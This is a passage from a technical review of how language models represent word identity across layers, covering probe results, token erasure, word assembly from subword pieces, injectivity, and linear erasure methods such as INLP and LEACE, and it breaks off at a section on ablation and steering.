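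The paper reports its largest drop in lemma accuracy for Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. But in the detailed results, only the nonlinear probes end near 0.25, with last-layer scores between 0.23 and 0.44. Linear probes still score between 0.61 and 0.80 in that layer.

The nonlinear probes also complicate the claim that lemmas become "increasingly non-linear" with depth. Halfway through most of the English models, they do better than the linear probes, as the claim predicts. In the last layer they often do worse, scoring 0.568 in Llama-3.1-8B compared with 0.749 for the linear probe. This probably reflects the nonlinear probe's limits, since a large enough network can do anything a linear probe can. The nonlinear probe has only 64 hidden units to distinguish thousands of lemmas, so a low score doesn't show that the information has disappeared.

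The decline is also not always steady. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy drops until the middle of the network and then partly recovers. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar pattern for exact tokens in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. Their linear probe transforms the vector at each position and compares the result with every row of the input embedding matrix. The probe identified the token most easily in the earliest layers and least easily around the middle. It then improved somewhat before getting worse again near the end.

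Rizwan and colleagues found that performance on tests of meaning, such as sentence classification and retrieval, often got worse in the layers where the token is hardest to read. It should have improved there if the model were replacing word identity with meaning. Errors on their paraphrase tests, in which sentences with different meanings look similar because they share words, were also most common in those layers. Shared words can therefore influence how similar two sentences look even in layers where a probe has trouble identifying those words.

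One possible reason for the dip in the middle is that the vectors there occupy fewer dimensions. Li and Subramani counted how many principal components account for 90% of the variance:

| Model | Width | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 461 | 451 | 446 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
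| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

In three of these models, a single principal component accounts for nearly all the variance in the middle layer, because a few coordinates have enormous values there, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Other dimensions still carry information. The linear probe identifies 67% of lemmas halfway through GPT-2 Small, which it could hardly do if the vectors had only one useful dimension. PCA on raw activations is therefore a poor guide to how many dimensions word identity occupies.

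### Why random labels can't isolate word identity

Li and Subramani compared their probes with control probes trained on random labels. Selectivity, the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's, never exceeds about 0.18 for English lemmas but is mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection. They conclude that the high lemma accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. However, their control would produce low selectivity even if the vectors encoded every word perfectly.

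Hewitt and Liang introduced this kind of control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) and tested it on part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that the control addresses the risk that a probe learns "walk" is a verb by memorising the word, without using its role in the sentence. For part of speech, subtracting the control probe's accuracy from the real probe's leaves the accuracy that requires more than knowing the word.

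When the property being probed is the word itself, subtracting the control probe's accuracy removes what the experiment is meant to measure. Suppose the vectors identify every word form perfectly. One probe can learn that "walk" and "walked" both belong to the lemma "walk", and the control probe can learn equally well that "walk" belongs to class 12 and "walked" to class 305. Both are nearly always right, so selectivity is close to zero. If the vectors held no information about the word, both probes would do badly, and selectivity would again be close to zero.

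Pimentel and colleagues had already criticised control tasks for a related reason in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They point out that the best solution to such a task is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. This table needs only the word's identity.

The Chinese results illustrate the problem. Chinese words hardly inflect, and the data contain 11,184 lemmas for 11,237 word forms, so identifying the lemma is almost the same task as identifying the form. In the results Li and Subramani list, the linear probes identify between 67% and 98% of lemmas, but their selectivity stays within 0.003 of zero, as expected.

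Where selectivity for lemmas is clearly positive, it probably measures how similarly the model represents different forms of one lemma. In Russian, which has almost three forms per lemma in these data, selectivity reaches 0.22. Turkish has slightly more forms per lemma, but its selectivity stays near zero in the Qwen models, possibly because the Turkish data set is by far the smallest, with 20,881 words.

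Li and Subramani caution that task difficulty could explain part of the gap between lemma and inflection accuracy. A lemma probe chooses among thousands of classes and an inflection probe among eight, and rare words cause many of the remaining errors. This is a good reason not to compare the two accuracies directly, but it is a weaker objection to the decline with depth, because the number of lemmas is the same in every layer.

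The random labels can help here. In the inflection experiment, the control probe presumably also chooses among eight classes, and its labels have nothing to do with grammar, so its accuracy depends on how well it can recognise individual word forms. Subtracting the published selectivity from the published accuracy gives the control probe's score:

| Model | Start | 25% depth | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
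| BERT-Base | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Guessing would score between roughly 13% and 36%, depending on how often each random label occurs. Word forms become harder to recognise by this measure, and a large number of classes can't be the reason, because the task has only eight. In Llama-3.1-8B, the whole drop occurs in the first quarter of the network.

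This reading assumes that the control score depends on the model's vectors and not just on the probe. The vectors do matter, although Hewitt and Liang wrote that control tasks "by construction can only be learned by the probe itself". When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a randomly initialised model, accuracy dropped substantially with all three of its probing methods. The scores are still only a rough measure, because a linear probe with eight classes has few weights to memorise thousands of arbitrary labels.

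### How training changes what the layers keep

If the layers learn to discard words, the decline across layers should get steeper during training. Li and Subramani tested this with saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Inflection was already easy to read at the earliest checkpoints, and that changed little afterwards. Lemma accuracy was highest at the early checkpoints and then fell.

The first Pythia checkpoint comes after a single training step, when the weights are still almost random. Accuracy is probably high that early only because untrained layers largely preserve the differences between token embeddings. As accuracy fell during training, selectivity for lemmas rose, so the control probe's accuracy must have fallen even faster. Training therefore seems to make individual word forms harder to recognise while preserving more of what the forms of one lemma have in common.

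The information a model keeps should also depend on what it has to predict. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared transformers trained for translation, for predicting the next token, and for filling in masked tokens. They measured how much information the vectors at each layer share with the input and output tokens, and how similar the vectors are across layers. In the next-token models, information about the past disappeared as predictions about the future formed. In the masked models, the vectors first took in context and partly lost the token's identity, which then reappeared in the top layers.

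It makes sense that a masked model would recover token identity in its later layers, because it has to output the token that belongs at the current position, while a next-token model has to output the next one. Li and Subramani's results for BERT, a masked model, show no such recovery, as lemma accuracy is lowest at the end. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Voita and colleagues trained their own models and measured exact tokens rather than lemmas, and a linear probe can miss information that a vector contains.

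### Token erasure

Averages over all words can hide large differences between positions. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that the current token becomes hard to read mainly when it is the last token of a word or name that the tokenizer has split.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, using 428,000 tokens of ordinary text. Each probe used the vector at one position to predict either the current token, one of the three tokens before it, or the next one. They then tested the probes on prompts about well-known subjects, such as "Star Wars". At the last token of a name, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. At "Wars", for example, the probes could no longer identify "Wars" or "Star". Accuracy did not drop this way at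 other tokens, including the earlier tokens of the same names.

The effect also appeared at the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these tokens means anything like "north" or "east", so information about "astern" is of little use once the model has identified the word. Token erasure at this position may therefore accompany a clearer representation of the whole word.

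To find out which sequences a model treats as units, Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score. For a sequence of *n* tokens ending at position *q*,

erasure score = [*δ*(*q*, 0) + Σ ± *δ*(*t*, *i*)] / (1 + 2*n*)

Here *δ*(*t*, *i*) is the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position *t* assigns to the correct token *i* places away. For each position in the sequence, the sum covers the two tokens before it. A term is added if the earlier token belongs to the sequence and subtracted if it doesn't. The score is high when the last token and the earlier tokens of the sequence become unreadable while the tokens before the sequence stay readable.

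In Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences that this method extracted from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names. The figure for Llama-3-8b was only 5%, perhaps because its vocabulary is four times as large, so fewer words are split into several tokens. Many of the sequences from Llama-3-8b were longer phrases, such as "thank you for your understanding". Recall was low in both models, and even in Llama-2-7b the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words. The average drop in probe accuracy is therefore much better evidence for erasure than the list of extracted sequences.

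"Erasure" may also be too strong a word. Feucht and colleagues trained each probe on tokens of all kinds and then applied it to the last tokens of words and names. If the model encodes the token along different directions at those positions, a general probe will fail even though the information is still there. They checked that an imbalance in the training data did not cause the drop, but a probe trained only on last tokens would be a more direct test. Their results cover only Llama models and only names the models have learned.

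The token-copying heads used to build the token lens attend mostly to the first token of a word. This fits the erasure results, since the exact token remains easy to read at that position.

### How the layers assemble words from their pieces

When a tokenizer splits a word, the word's identity has to form in the network before it can fade. At the word's last token, the whole word becomes easier to read as the token itself becomes harder to read. Li and Subramani's results include an example from Qwen2.5-7B, whose tokenizer splits many Russian words. A linear probe on the last token identifies only 31.5% of the lemmas at the start of the network, 96% a quarter of the way up, and 69.6% in the last layer.

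Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, traced this process in four models, mainly Llama2-7B. They split common words that normally have their own token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they looked for the input embedding closest to the vector at the last piece. By layer 15 of 32, the closest embedding was the original word's in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words had such a match in at least one layer. When a typing error caused the split, the closest embedding at the best layer matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases.

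Words that are always split into several tokens have no single embedding to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues tested these words by inserting the last token's vector into a new prompt in which the model had to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", a store of words that it can recognise from their pieces.

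They attribute this store to the feed-forward blocks. For words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", they deleted only the feed-forward outputs that resembled the embedding of the whole word, which affected about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random outputs made little difference. When the model was asked for the capital of a country whose name was split, its accuracy also fell, from 88% to 41%, compared with 74% after random deletions.

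Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the contribution of attention from that of the feed-forward blocks. They split single-token words and measured success by "canonicity", the cosine similarity near the end of the network between the vector at the last piece and the vector of the intact word. They then paired successful splits with failed ones:

- In pairs with the same last piece, only the first piece differs. The split "po" + "or" reconstructs "poor" well, with a canonicity of 0.91, while "err" + "or" reconstructs "error" badly, with 0.48.
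- In pairs with the same first piece, only the last piece differs. The split "fo" + "lder" reaches 0.94, while "fo" + "od" reaches 0.51.

Information about "po" or "err" can reach "or" only through attention. Busigin and Pinter took the attention output at "or" from the run with "poor" and inserted it into the run with "error". They measured how far this moved the final vector towards "poor", where 0% means no change and 100% means as similar to "poor" as in the run with "poor". In Llama2-7B, inserting the output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) moved the vector 53% of the way on average. No other single component in any layer had a larger effect.

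In the pairs that share a first piece, the same intervention closed only 1% of the gap, because attention brings in nearly the same information in both runs. Inserting the output of layer 1's feed-forward block closed 53% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that the model assembles a word in two stages: attention carries a signal about the earlier piece to the last position, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last piece.

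Attention also carries information between separate words, so the researchers repeated the test on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the intervention closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary pairs and 50.8% for split words. The effect of attention is thus about eight times larger when the model must assemble a word.

Three of the layer's heads together account for 39 of the 53 percentage points. Their output is only weakly aligned with the embedding of the whole word (average cosine similarity 0.053), so attention doesn't produce the finished word. Busigin and Pinter argue that the feed-forward block doesn't retrieve it in a single discrete lookup either, because that would make canonicity jump suddenly. When they gradually scaled the block's output from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is still compatible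 with Kaplan and colleagues' description of an inner lexicon, because they allow a word's representation to build up from several vectors and in more than one layer.

Words split into more pieces take more layers to complete. Two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, with the middle pieces passing information along. All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested showed the two stages, but at different speeds. Models with rotary position embeddings needed one to five layers, while models that learn a vector for each position needed five to ten.

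These experiments cover only words that have their own token, so they don't establish that the model processes naturally split words the same way. In layer 30 of Llama2-7B's 32, the vector of a successful split had a similarity of about 0.95 to its own intact word, while the vector of the failed split in the same pair had a similarity of only 0.43 to that word. Even this late, then, the vectors still depended strongly on which word the model had read, at least for words without context. Part of this difference may come from the model's predictions of the next text, since different words have different likely continuations.

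### Lossless but hard to read

One mathematical result seems to completely contradict the idea that word identity fades. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost never produce the same vector at the last token of a decoder-only transformer. This property, called injectivity, means that the vector in principle determines the entire prompt, including the current word.

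The proof has three steps:

1. If every component is a smooth function of a certain kind (real-analytic), so is the squared distance between the vectors of two prompts, as a function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can always choose weights that separate the two prompts, for example by having a head attend to the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore separate them with probability one.
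3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights but can't squash a region with volume into a set without volume, so training doesn't create collisions either.

The theorem fails when two tokens have exactly the same embedding, because no later layer can separate them, and its proof doesn't cover activation functions with sharp corners. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which summarises the proof, also notes that real models store numbers with finite precision. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions with billions of comparisons in six models and found none. The smallest distances were far above their threshold of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and in GPT-2 Small they grew with depth.

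A linear probe can still fail on such vectors. Suppose that a model's vectors had only one number, with these invented values:

| | After "river" | After "the" |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" | 0 | 2 |
| "shore" | 1 | 3 |

All four values differ, so the number determines both the word and its context. But a linear probe on a single number can only apply a threshold, and no threshold separates 0 and 2 from 1 and 3. Injectivity requires only that the vectors differ, while the probe would also need the word to shift the vector in the same direction in every context.

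The task is much easier for someone who already knows that the previous word is "river", because only 0 and 1 are possible. Nikolaou and colleagues use this fact in SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at all positions in one layer. It tries tokens at the first position until the model produces the observed vector, keeps the match, and moves on to the next position. Because SIPIT runs the model itself and has already recovered the earlier tokens, it can succeed even if the token makes only a tiny difference to the vector. Recovering a prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes between injectivity, which guarantees a single correct answer, and the difficulty of computing that answer efficiently.

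Injectivity and fading are therefore compatible. The theorem holds for models with random weights as well as for trained ones, so it cannot explain how training organises the information. Injectivity is also a weak requirement. Even if 20 directions were deleted from every vector, two prompts would remain distinguishable unless their vectors differed only along those directions. The decline with depth in Li and Subramani's experiments is in how easily a linear probe can recognise the word, and token erasure may be the same kind of decline.

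Ease of access may matter for the model too, because each attention head also starts with a linear map of a rescaled vector. For this reason, *TIDE* (2026) proposes an architecture that gives every layer direct access to the token, separately from the residual stream. The paper criticises the standard design for supplying the token's identity only at the embedding layer, and links this to problems with rare tokens and with contexts that the model fails to distinguish.

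## How many dimensions word identity needs

"Low-dimensional" has at least three meanings in research on word identity. It can mean that a few directions hold most of the variance in a model's vectors, that a few directions are enough to identify the word, or that an analyst has to delete only a few directions to stop any linear probe from identifying it. These three counts can differ greatly within a single layer, so figures such as 20, 50 and 256 dimensions may be estimates of different quantities.

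### How small a code can be

Suppose each word has its own string of 15 numbers, each either +1 or −1. There are 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 such strings, slightly more than the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. To identify a word from its string, a linear readout takes the dot product of that string with every word's string and picks the word with the highest score. The correct word scores 15. Words whose strings differ from the correct one in one position score 14 − 1 = 13, and all others score lower. Fifteen dimensions are therefore enough to identify any of 32,768 words.

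Two dimensions can be enough for even more words. If 50,000 word vectors are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each has a higher dot product with itself than with any other. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) explains that, in a readout without added constants, a word can never get the highest score if its weight vector lies inside the region enclosed by the other words' vectors. No vector on a circle lies inside the region enclosed by the others, so every word can get the highest score.

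However, neighbouring words have a cosine similarity of cos(2π/50,000) = 0.999999992, so the correct word scores only about 8 parts in a billion higher than its neighbours. Standard 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 60 billionths apart, so they can't represent a difference that small.

A model is unlikely to arrange its words this neatly. As a simple baseline, give each of *V* words a random direction in *k* dimensions. The cosine similarity between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*k*, and the probability that it exceeds a value *c* is roughly e<sup>−*kc*²/2</sup>. Since each word has about *V* rivals, the expected number of rivals with a cosine above *c* is *V*e<sup>−*kc*²/2</sup>. Setting this number to 1 gives the cosine of the closest rival:

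*c* ≈ √(2 ln *V* / *k*)

For 32,000 words, the formula gives a cosine of 0.07 in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-2-7b's residual stream, and 0.28 in 256 dimensions. The approximation fails in 20 dimensions, where it gives 1.02, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. If each word were assigned a random string of 20 values, each +1 or −1, about 3% of the words would share their string with another word, since there are only about a million such strings.

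For the random codes, the table uses the exact distribution of random directions, which avoids this failure and gives slightly lower values than the formula. The last column shows the smallest disturbance that could make the readout choose the wrong word, as a fraction of the vector's length. It equals half the distance to the nearest other word's vector.

| Code | Words | Dimensions | Cosine of closest rival | Smallest harmful disturbance |
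|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 50,000 | 2 | 0.999999992 | 0.00006 |
| Strings of +1 and −1 | 32,768 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Random directions | 32,000 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Random directions | 32,000 | 256 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Random directions | 32,000 | 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.68 |

The number of dimensions a model needs depends mainly on noise, which here means everything else in the vector that overlaps with the directions for words. Vocabulary size has little effect. Quadrupling it to 128,000 words raises the formula's value for 256 dimensions only from 0.28 to 0.30.

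Suppose context adds a random vector four times as long as the word's own. If the added vector is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its typical size along any one direction is 4/√4,096, or about 0.06, far below 0.68. If it is confined to the same 20 dimensions as the word, its typical size is 4/√20, or about 0.9, well above 0.35. A 20-dimensional code can therefore work only if the model keeps most other information out of those 20 dimensions.

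### A model with 16-dimensional inputs

A language model can learn from a 16-bit code for each token. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) replaced the learned input embeddings of models with about 1.7 billion parameters with binary codes that stay fixed during training. Each of the 49,152 tokens has a string of 16 zeros and ones, repeated 128 times to fill the model's 2,048 input dimensions. The repetition adds no independent directions, so the input vectors span at most 16 dimensions. The layers and the output matrix learn as usual.

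Bochkov trained four variants of this design and one ordinary model, each for 100 billion predictions. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the variants scored 42.3–44.5% and the ordinary model scored 47.7%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the variants scored 70.5–71.5% and the ordinary model scored 72.7%.

In a smaller experiment, *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) used fixed 16-bit codes for 65,536 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, averaged 2.36 with these codes and 2.44 with learned embeddings. Perplexity varied by almost 5% between training runs of the same design, so this difference doesn't show that the fixed codes are better.

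Sixteen dimensions are enough for a working model to distinguish its input tokens. Bochkov notes that 16 is the minimum for binary codes but not for embeddings with real-valued entries, as the circle also illustrates. Later layers can expand the code, so the experiment doesn't show how many dimensions they use for word identity.

Ordinary models also gain flexibility by using more than 16 dimensions from the start. A linear map on 16 dimensions has only 16 adjustable weights for each output, so it can't assign thousands of words independent values, such as 1 for "bank" and 0 for every other word. With learned embeddings in the same model, the map has up to 2,048 weights per output. This extra flexibility may partly explain why the ordinary model did better on most of the tests.

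### Deleting a property with linear methods

Identifying a word takes only one good readout, while erasing it means defeating every possible linear readout. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed doing this in rounds, with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project out the directions that the classifier uses.
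3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does no better than guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on gender associations in GloVe word vectors, using 7,500 words associated with men, 7,500 with women, and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two genders apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85%, because INLP targets only linear classifiers. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender.

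Much of the 35-round figure may come from the INLP method itself. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared INLP with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds and changed the rest of the space less.

INLP can delete more dimensions than necessary, as an invented two-dimensional example shows. Suppose "bank" averages (1, 1), "lender" averages (−1, −1), and context adds noise with a variance of 1 to the first coordinate and 9 to the second. The best linear classifier weights the first coordinate nine times as heavily as the second because it is less noisy. After INLP deletes that classifier's direction, the averages still differ along the remaining one, so a second round deletes the rest of the space. Deleting the direction between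 the averages, (1, 1), would have made them equal in one step.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that equal averages are exactly what linear erasure requires. No linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the covariance between the vectors and the labels is zero. For coordinate *i* of the vector and word *j*, this covariance is

Cov(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*<sub>*j*</sub>) = *P*(*j*) × (average of *x*<sub>*i*</sub> for word *j* − overall average of *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

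Here *z*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if the word is *j* and 0 otherwise, and *P*(*j*) is the frequency of word *j*. The covariance is zero for every coordinate and word only when all words have the same average vector.

If all words have the same average vector, a probe trained with a convex loss, as most are, can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. Convexity makes the probe's average loss over a word's occurrences at least as high as its loss at the word's average vector. Since that vector is the same for every word, the probe's output there is too, and always guessing that output would do at least as well.

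An eraser therefore has to delete every direction in which the averages differ. The averages of *c* classes differ in at most *c* − 1 independent directions. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's vectors. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

Erasing the same number of dimensions can do very different amounts of damage. The erasure method LEACE rescales the vectors so that their variance is equal in all directions, deletes the relevant subspace, and reverses the rescaling. Among all linear erasures, this changes the vectors least on average. Using LEACE to delete part-of-speech information before every layer of LLaMA-7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A similar method that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24. Deleting a random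 subspace of the same size had no visible effect.

### Erasing a whole vocabulary

For a vocabulary of *V* tokens and *d*-dimensional vectors, the tokens' average vectors can differ in up to *d* or *V* − 1 independent directions, whichever is smaller. GPT-2 Small has about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If its token averages differ in all 768 directions, the only complete linear erasure of token identity replaces every vector with the same one, which also deletes all other information.

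By contrast, the code made of +1 and −1 keeps the averages of all 32,768 words in a 15-dimensional subspace. Deleting those 15 dimensions removes the differences between the averages, even if the code is part of a vector with thousands of other dimensions. The number of dimensions needed is therefore the rank of the word averages after subtracting the overall average. Vocabulary size and vector width set only an upper limit on that number.

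Completely erasing word identity would also remove much of what a linear probe can learn about meaning and grammar. If every word has the same average vector, so does every group of words, such as nouns or names of animals, and a linear probe can't detect any property that the word alone determines.

Ait Hou and Hwa's lexical identity subspace (LIS) has a narrower purpose, which is to separate a word from its synonym while leaving their shared meaning intact. Removing the differences between their 62 synonym pairs requires deleting at most 62 dimensions, but a whole vocabulary has far more synonyms, and their differences could still span the entire space.

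Erasure is harder in practice than the theorem suggests, because the theorem applies only to the vectors used to compute the averages. The experiment on languages by Punglia and colleagues may illustrate this. The averages of eleven languages differ in at most ten directions, but after they deleted ten directions, new probes could still identify the language almost perfectly. One likely reason is that they estimated the subspace on one set of math problems and deleted it from vectors for another set, where the averages were probably slightly different. Rare words would pose a similar problem, because an analyst would have to estimate their averages from only a few sentences.

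### Three answers for one layer

The three meanings of "low-dimensional" can give three different numbers even in a simple case. Imagine a layer with 31 dimensions:

- One dimension holds the topic of the text, with a variance of 100.
- Fifteen dimensions hold the code of +1 and −1, each with a variance of 1.
- The other fifteen hold a second code of the same kind, in which the strings are randomly reassigned to different words.

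The topic dimension accounts for 77% of the layer's total variance but carries no information about the word if topics and words are independent. Either set of fifteen dimensions is enough to identify the word, but an analyst has to delete all thirty to erase it, because the averages differ along both sets.

If the second code repeated the first, the averages would lie in a 15-dimensional subspace that combines the two sets, and 15 deletions would be enough. Deleting just one of the two sets of fifteen would still fail. So the number of directions to delete depends on how many different codes the vector contains, not how many copies.

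### What researchers have measured

Most measurements on trained models are of variance. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components account for 40–90% of the variance in the residual streams of six models, whose vectors have about 5,000 dimensions. The analysis combined the vectors from all layers, so part of this variance may come from differences between layers.

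These figures can't be used to estimate how many dimensions word identity needs, because in Li and Subramani's results for GPT-2 Small, a linear probe can identify most lemmas even where one component holds nearly all the variance.

The variance of token embeddings is also concentrated in the strongest directions. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) found that the singular values of embedding matrices, which measure the strength of each direction, drop steeply. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives such a drop from word frequencies. Under its assumptions, the variance along the *k*-th strongest direction falls with *k* at the same rate as the frequency of the *k*-th most common token. The strongest directions may therefore mainly distinguish common words, and a subspace chosen by variance could fail to distinguish rare ones.

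Singular values can drop steeply even when the rank is high. A direction with a small singular value adds little variance, but a linear probe can give it a large weight, and an eraser has to delete it.

Other studies estimate intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within a set of points. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but spans a plane, and a curved surface can extend into many more directions than its intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension of the embeddings is therefore a lower limit on the size of a subspace that contains them all, and it doesn't show how many directions an analyst must delete.

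A common estimator, TwoNN, compares the distances *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> from each of *N* points to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

intrinsic dimension ≈ *N* / Σ ln(*r*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sub>1</sub>)

The distances *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> tend to be closer together in higher dimensions, which makes the sum smaller and the estimate larger. But the estimate may have little to do with the number of directions. For example, every word in the code of +1 and −1 has 15 equally near neighbours, so *r*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sub>1</sub> is always 1 and the formula divides by zero.

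*Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) concluded that embedding spaces are low-dimensional, but its estimates for Pythia models rose with model size, reaching 122 dimensions for the 12-billion-parameter model. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) reproduced this rise, starting from 27 dimensions for the 160-million-parameter model, and traced it to a group of unusually short vectors.

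In a high-dimensional space, two ordinary embeddings of length *ρ* that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4*ρ* apart, but each is only about *ρ* from every short vector. An ordinary token's two nearest neighbours are therefore both short vectors at almost the same distance, which makes the dimension estimate too high. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors or scaled all vectors to the same length, the estimates for Pythia fell to between about 10 and 17 at every model size. Removing a random tenth raised them slightly.

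The corrected estimates are similarly low for several other models. With scaled vectors, Quemy obtained 12 dimensions for GPT-2, 13 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 34 for Qwen 3.8-27B. For GLM-4.7, however, the two corrections give different estimates, 90 with scaling and 18 with the short vectors removed. Quemy attributes the difference to 485 near-zero vectors that all point in the same direction.

In later layers, intrinsic dimension depends on the text as well as the model. *Less is More* (2025) measured it around individual tokens in the last layer of RoBERTa, a bidirectional model like BERT, and found that it varied widely between tokens. Fine-tuning the model on a set of dialogues clearly lowered the estimates for similar dialogues but barely changed them for text from Wikipedia or Reddit.

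The most relevant measurement for erasure would be the rank of the word averages in each layer, but none of these studies reports it. Li and Subramani's linear probes already compute most of what it requires. Each column of *X*<sup>T</sup>*Y* in their formula for the probe's weights is the sum of the vectors for one lemma, and dividing that sum by the lemma's number of occurrences gives the average.

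Counting independent directions would still be misleading, because random variation between sentences makes almost any set of estimated averages span all the available dimensions. Deleting the strongest directions among the averages a few at a time, retraining the probe each time, and measuring how quickly its accuracy falls on new sentences would be more informative.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* reports the closest existing experiment on erasing token identity. It splits text into single characters and deletes one direction for each recovered word, only at that word's characters. Each deletion removes one dimension, but the directions for a whole vocabulary could together span the entire residual stream. The experiment also doesn't test linear erasure, which must apply the same deletion to every word. When the deleted direction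 depends on the word, a new probe could use the missing direction to identify the word.

### Where 20, 50 and 256 belong

The best-known figures for word identity fit into the three meanings as follows:

| Meaning | Figures for word identity |
|---|---|
| Directions with the most variance | 20 and 50, for differences between synonyms in MLP activations |
| Directions sufficient to identify the word | 256, for small word-arithmetic tasks in the residual stream; 16, for Bochkov's input codes |
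| Directions to delete before no linear probe works | No measurement; at most the width of the vector or the number of words minus one |

Ait Hou and Hwa selected their 20 and 50 directions by variance, and they don't report whether a new probe could still identify the word after those directions were deleted. Twenty dimensions could hold a code for the study's 407 words, since nine binary digits are enough. But deleting 20 directions would completely erase the identities of those words only if their average vectors differed in no other direction. Otherwise, full erasure could take as many as 406 deletions.

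*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* gives the figure of 256 dimensions for reading word identity. The calculation for random codes makes it plausible that 256 dimensions could identify all 32,000 of Llama 2's tokens with a comfortable margin. Even if that were confirmed, erasing word identity completely with a linear method might still require deleting all 4,096 dimensions of the stream.

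## Whether the model uses the directions that analysts find

A probe can read a word from directions that have no effect on the model's output. GPT-2's MLP activations affect the rest of the model only through the matrix *W*<sub>out</sub>, which maps 3,072 numbers to 768. At least 2,304 independent directions therefore map to zero, so information along them never leaves the layer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these directions make up three quarters of the space.

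The lexical identity subspace (LIS) lies in this 3,072-dimensional space. A random direction there has, on average, three quarters of its squared length in the part that *W*<sub>out</sub> maps to zero. The share for the LIS could be smaller or larger. Ait Hou and Hwa don't report it, although calculating it would take only the LIS directions and *W*<sub>out</sub>. Their cosine similarity scores also include the part that *W*<sub>out</sub> maps to zero, even though it can't affect later layers.

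### Ablation, patching and steering

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the vector while the model is running and measure how its predictions change. For a direction *v* of length one, they have three main options:

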